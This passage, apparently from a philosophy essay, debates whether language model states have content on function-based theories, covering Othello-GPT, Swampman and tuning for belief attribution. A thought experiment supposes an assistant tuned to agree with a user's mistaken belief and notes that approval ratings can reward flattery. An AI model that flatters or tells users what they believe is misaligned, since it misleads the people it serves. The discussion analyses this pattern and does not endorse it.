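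On the function-based account, training kept these states because information about the board helped the network predict legal moves. If one of these states marked an empty square as occupied, it would be wrong about the board, even if the network happened to predict the next move correctly.

Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that Othello is unusually favourable to their argument, because it has fixed pieces and exact rules. They expect pre-training to produce content of this kind only in limited domains. Belief is a less favourable case, because the list of moves in Othello completely determines the board, whereas a story about Ben moving the keys while Anna is out may leave open whether he phoned her afterwards. But people who miss a change usually keep their earlier beliefs, so training on stories could still favour states that track what characters have learned.

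### Content without understanding

A cell in the visual cortex can represent an edge without knowing what an edge is. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that states in a language model may likewise represent things without knowing what they are. They don't claim that models understand anything or have beliefs.

In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's content may be "alien". A model may track features that help it predict text or earn rewards but don't correspond to human concepts. For instance, it might have a state for characters whose statements conflict with the rest of a story. Such a state would have content but wouldn't be about belief, because it would apply both to Anna when she is mistaken about her keys and to Ben when he lies about them.

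Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They argue that models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, including function-based ones, and consider whether models have the right dispositions to act. But having beliefs doesn't guarantee the ability to attribute them to others, as the Nicaraguan homesigners' results suggest.

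### A thought experiment about tuning and belief

Coelho Mollo and Millière don't apply their argument to belief attribution, but the following thought experiment does.

Developers make several copies of a pre-trained model and tune each as a household assistant. They reward one copy, the truth-tuned one, for true statements, and another, the agreement-tuned one, for answers that fit what the user believes, even if she is mistaken. In every exchange, Ben has told the assistant that he moved Anna's keys from the drawer to his bag. The assistant also knows whether Anna saw him do it. The table shows which answer each kind of tuning would reward, and what a model would answer if it just repeated the place Anna mentions.

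| Exchange | Truth-tuned | Agreement-tuned | Repeating her words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna missed the move and writes "My keys are in the drawer, aren't they?" | Bag | Drawer | Drawer |
| Anna missed the move and writes "Where are my keys?" | Bag | Drawer | No answer |
| Anna saw the move but tests the assistant by writing "My keys are in the drawer, aren't they?" | Bag | Bag | Drawer |

The truth-tuned copy should always answer "bag", so training on these exchanges doesn't reward it for tracking what Anna believes. This would change if the developers also asked it where Anna *thinks* the keys are. The true answer would then be "drawer" in the first two cases and "bag" in the third. Rewarding true statements can therefore select states for tracking beliefs, but only if some of the statements are about beliefs or depend on them.

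For the agreement-tuned copy, Anna's belief does affect the reward. But if every exchange were like the first, the copy could earn the same reward by repeating her words, and tuning wouldn't train it to track anything more than wording. The other two exchanges matter because repeating her words doesn't earn the reward there.

Developers can't observe Anna's beliefs directly, so they might reward the model for answers she rates highly. She may approve of "They're in the drawer" if she rates it immediately, because it agrees with her, but she probably won't if she has already opened the drawer and found it empty. Immediate ratings could select states for tracking her belief, but they could also select states for tracking flattery or a confident tone. Later ratings depend more on where the keys really are.

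Rewarding the model for correcting Anna's mistakes would be a better way to select for tracking belief. If she missed the move, a good reply would be "You may remember leaving them in the drawer, but Ben moved them to his bag." If she saw the move, she wouldn't need the explanation, so judges could prefer a shorter reply. The model would then have to track where the keys are and whether Anna's belief about them is true. The developers would still need to vary the wording so that no phrase in her message revealed whether she had seen the move.

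### Identical copies and Swampman

Søgaard objects that if tuning gives a model reference to the world, two identical models could differ in whether they have it. He imagines a pre-trained model that is already so good at dialogue that tuning doesn't change its parameters. The tuned model would then refer to things and the original would not, although their parameters are the same. If people copied both models and shared them online, only copies of the tuned one would understand language, which Søgaard finds absurd.

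Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that if tuning changed nothing, it may not have selected anything, so the two models would be alike. But Søgaard also considers a change to one parameter in its hundredth decimal place, and it is hard to see how so small a change could determine whether a model has content.

Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a similar case, in which a model that has only been pre-trained happens to end up with the same parameters as a fully tuned model. They accept that its states would lack any content that depends on tuning, though they might have some content from pre-training. Søgaard describes the result in terms of understanding, which makes it sound stranger than it is, since Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that the two models' states would differ in what they are about. Burge's example of a patient with arthritis shows that a difference in history can change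 what a person's belief is about without changing anything inside the person.

The result is still odd when applied to belief. Suppose we tune one copy of the assistant to track Anna's beliefs and another to repeat her words, and the two models turn out identical. Anna then tests them as in the third exchange, and both answer "drawer". The first has made a mistake about what Anna believes, while the second has done what training selected it to do. No test of the two models could reveal this difference, because it lies entirely in their training.

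Donald Davidson's Swampman is an extreme case of this problem. In his 1987 thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates an exact duplicate of a person. The duplicate behaves just as that person would, but neither evolution nor learning has shaped its states, so standard function-based theories imply that those states have no content. On these theories, a duplicate of Anna that walked to the drawer would not believe that her keys were there. Many philosophers find this hard to accept.

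Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the parallel conclusion about a model whose random starting parameters happen to match those of a trained model. They argue that without a history of selection, nothing would make some of its outputs correct and others incorrect. But they think even a brief period of tuning could begin to give its states content. Landau and Keren report that the philosopher Nicholas Shea similarly holds that Swampman's states could acquire content once it began to learn from its successes and failures.

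The Swampman objection does little to help critics of language models. If Swampman has beliefs from the start, then content does not require a history of selection, and an untuned model might have content because of how it works now. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) explores an alternative account of content that does not rely on functions derived from a system's history. But any such account needs another way to distinguish a correct state from a mistaken one, or it will face the disjunction problem again.

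### The world, the text or the judges

A more serious difficulty is that training might select states for carrying information about something other than the world, such as text. Mallory (2026), in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies a function-based theory to an algorithm that learns a vector for each word. He compares these vectors to what Ruth Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe a situation and direct a response at the same time. A shout of "Dinner!", for example, reports that food is ready and calls people to the table. Mallory concludes that the descriptive content of a word's vector concerns the contexts where the word appears. On this view, the vector for "key" is about where people write "key" rather than about keys.

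Mallory studies a much simpler system than a current language model, so his conclusion doesn't rule out what Coelho Mollo and Millière say about Othello-GPT or preference tuning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye draw a similar conclusion about tuned models. They argue that models learn to predict tokens throughout training, so any implicit beliefs they have must be about statistical relations between tokens. This description fits tuning on example answers better than it fits DPO, which compares whole responses and rewards the one judges prefer. Even if a system performs only one task, its states can still have a further function, as the example of the heart shows.

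However, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) argues that pre-trained states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that tuning redirects them toward human beliefs. The DPO expression contains the probabilities of two texts and depends on which one the judges preferred, but it has no term for Canberra or any other part of the world. If the judges all thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, DPO would reward "Sydney".

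Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof in the early twentieth century, shows how this could happen. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that Hans was responding to small movements people made without realising it, and that he failed when nobody present knew the answer. People had rewarded him for correct sums, and he had learned to watch them instead of doing the arithmetic.

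Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that judges usually recognise the truth on simple questions, which is why their preferences are useful. But when the judges are wrong, the reward depends on what they believe rather than on what is true. The argument from tuning is therefore stronger when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when it is based on whether a program runs.

Tuning a model on the judges' beliefs would not teach it to attribute beliefs to them either. The model's only state about Australia's capital might be one that tracks what the judges believe about it. To represent the judges as mistaken, the model would need to keep their view separate from the fact.

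Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, proposes that a model represents a class of appropriate language that its makers construct, rather than directly representing the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that function-based theories lose their explanatory force when applied to models. Their credibility, he says, comes from their application to animals, which evolution selected for success at things like feeding and fleeing, whereas developers select models for adequate language.

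This worry about pre-training is reasonable, but it does not account for how much the standard of adequacy can vary. A handler who rewards a sniffer dog only after finding drugs in a suitcase selects for a response to drugs, even though the reward comes from a person. Similarly, whether a model's answer counts as adequate may depend on the facts. The comparison is imperfect because the dog can smell the drugs, while a text-only model depends on what others have written.

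Patrick Butlin's *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021) gave a different account of how a system could acquire functions that concern the world. Butlin argued that language models can't represent ordinary objects because they perform only linguistic tasks, but that chatbots may have tasks that concern the world outside language. Søgaard reports that Butlin expected chatbots to learn what is happening in particular places mainly from what people tell them, and required them to defer to experts about how to apply a concept. Søgaard replies that pre-trained models meet similar conditions if we count the people who wrote their training texts as experts.

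Butlin's emphasis on tasks suits the household assistant. If its task is to help Anna find things, states that track where the keys are could help. States that track what she believes could help too, since what she needs may differ from what she literally asks for. But some process must also keep the states that help with the task and change those that don't. A model whose parameters stay fixed after release doesn't learn in this way from its conversations with Anna.

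### Profiles, correction and the first representations

Several critics in 2026 accept part of Coelho Mollo and Millière's account but think it is incomplete. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, objects to treating reference as a link between one word and one thing. We judge whether someone is referring to Paris by how she uses the name, for example whether she can distinguish the French city from Paris, Texas, and accept corrections. Rhee calls this wider pattern of use a referential profile. He thinks training can turn traces of such patterns in human language into stable numerical relations inside a model, which would give the model a derivative form of reference.

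This helps with "believes", which is hard to connect to a single kind of thing. A profile for Anna's belief might include what she saw, what she will say and where she will look. But a rich pattern can still be wrong. Suppose a model misses a sentence saying that Anna watched Ben, and so consistently treats her as ignorant of the move. Its answers about her would fit together perfectly. To explain why they are mistaken, Rhee's account needs a standard of correctness, either the one that a theory of function is meant to provide or a different one.

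In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) grants for the sake of argument that models' states have content, but argues that having content doesn't give a system corrective control, the ability to detect and repair new errors. A laboratory instrument and a text-only model might both produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." The sentence means the same in both cases, but the laboratory has standards and further tests that could expose a mistake, while the model may have produced the number only because such numbers are common in similar texts. Corrective control belongs to a model together with its tools, records and reviewers.

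The household assistant has little corrective control over its view of Anna if it sees only one message. Suppose it concludes that she thinks the keys are in the drawer, but Ben phoned her a minute ago and changed her mind. The assistant's state may well have the function of tracking her belief, and so be mistaken, but the assistant can't discover the mistake until she replies. Reynolds also predicts that human preference feedback should improve how well a model's answers fit a conversation before it makes them easier to correct against the facts. That is a good reason not to treat Anna's approval as evidence that the assistant has understood her.

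Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, questions whether function-based theories can explain how a system comes to have representations at all. Wu is concerned with states that a system uses because of what they are about, and whose failures are failures for the system itself, not only for an observer. Theories that explain content by how a system uses its states seem to assume that the system is already organised to use them as representations.

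One answer is that learning can shape a state and its use together. Early in training, a network's states may carry only a little information about the Othello board, and later layers may use it badly. As prediction improves, the states and their use can both change gradually, so the network need not start with any representations. Wu would still ask when a state that merely carries statistics becomes one the network uses as a representation of the board. That point may well be vague, but this doesn't show that the change never happens.

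### States that respond to characters' beliefs

The experiments by Steele and colleagues described earlier show that models can use internal states to answer questions about what characters believe. This is stronger evidence than probing alone, because a probe may detect information that the model never uses.

But a state's effects on behavior don't settle what the state is about. A researcher who makes a frog snap by stimulating certain cells has shown that the cells control snapping, but not whether snapping at a lead pellet is a mistake. To settle that, a function-based theory also has to explain why frogs have these cells. The same question applies to the router that Steele and colleagues found, which selects between belief and reality. Training may have kept it because it separates what characters believe from what is true, or because it selects words that often follow "thinks". Either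 could account for the effects of changing it.

A researcher could investigate this by training separate small models on two sets of stories. In the first set, a character who doesn't see an object being moved would think it is in its old place, and a character who does would think it is in the new one. In the second set, "thinks" would always introduce the old place, regardless of what the character saw. If both sets produced the same kind of router, finding one in an ordinary language model would be poor evidence that training had selected it for tracking beliefs. If only the first set produced it, that would suggest that training kept it because of the information about what characters had seen. The researcher could then test whether the same router also guided predictions about what characters would do, including in stories without the word "thinks".
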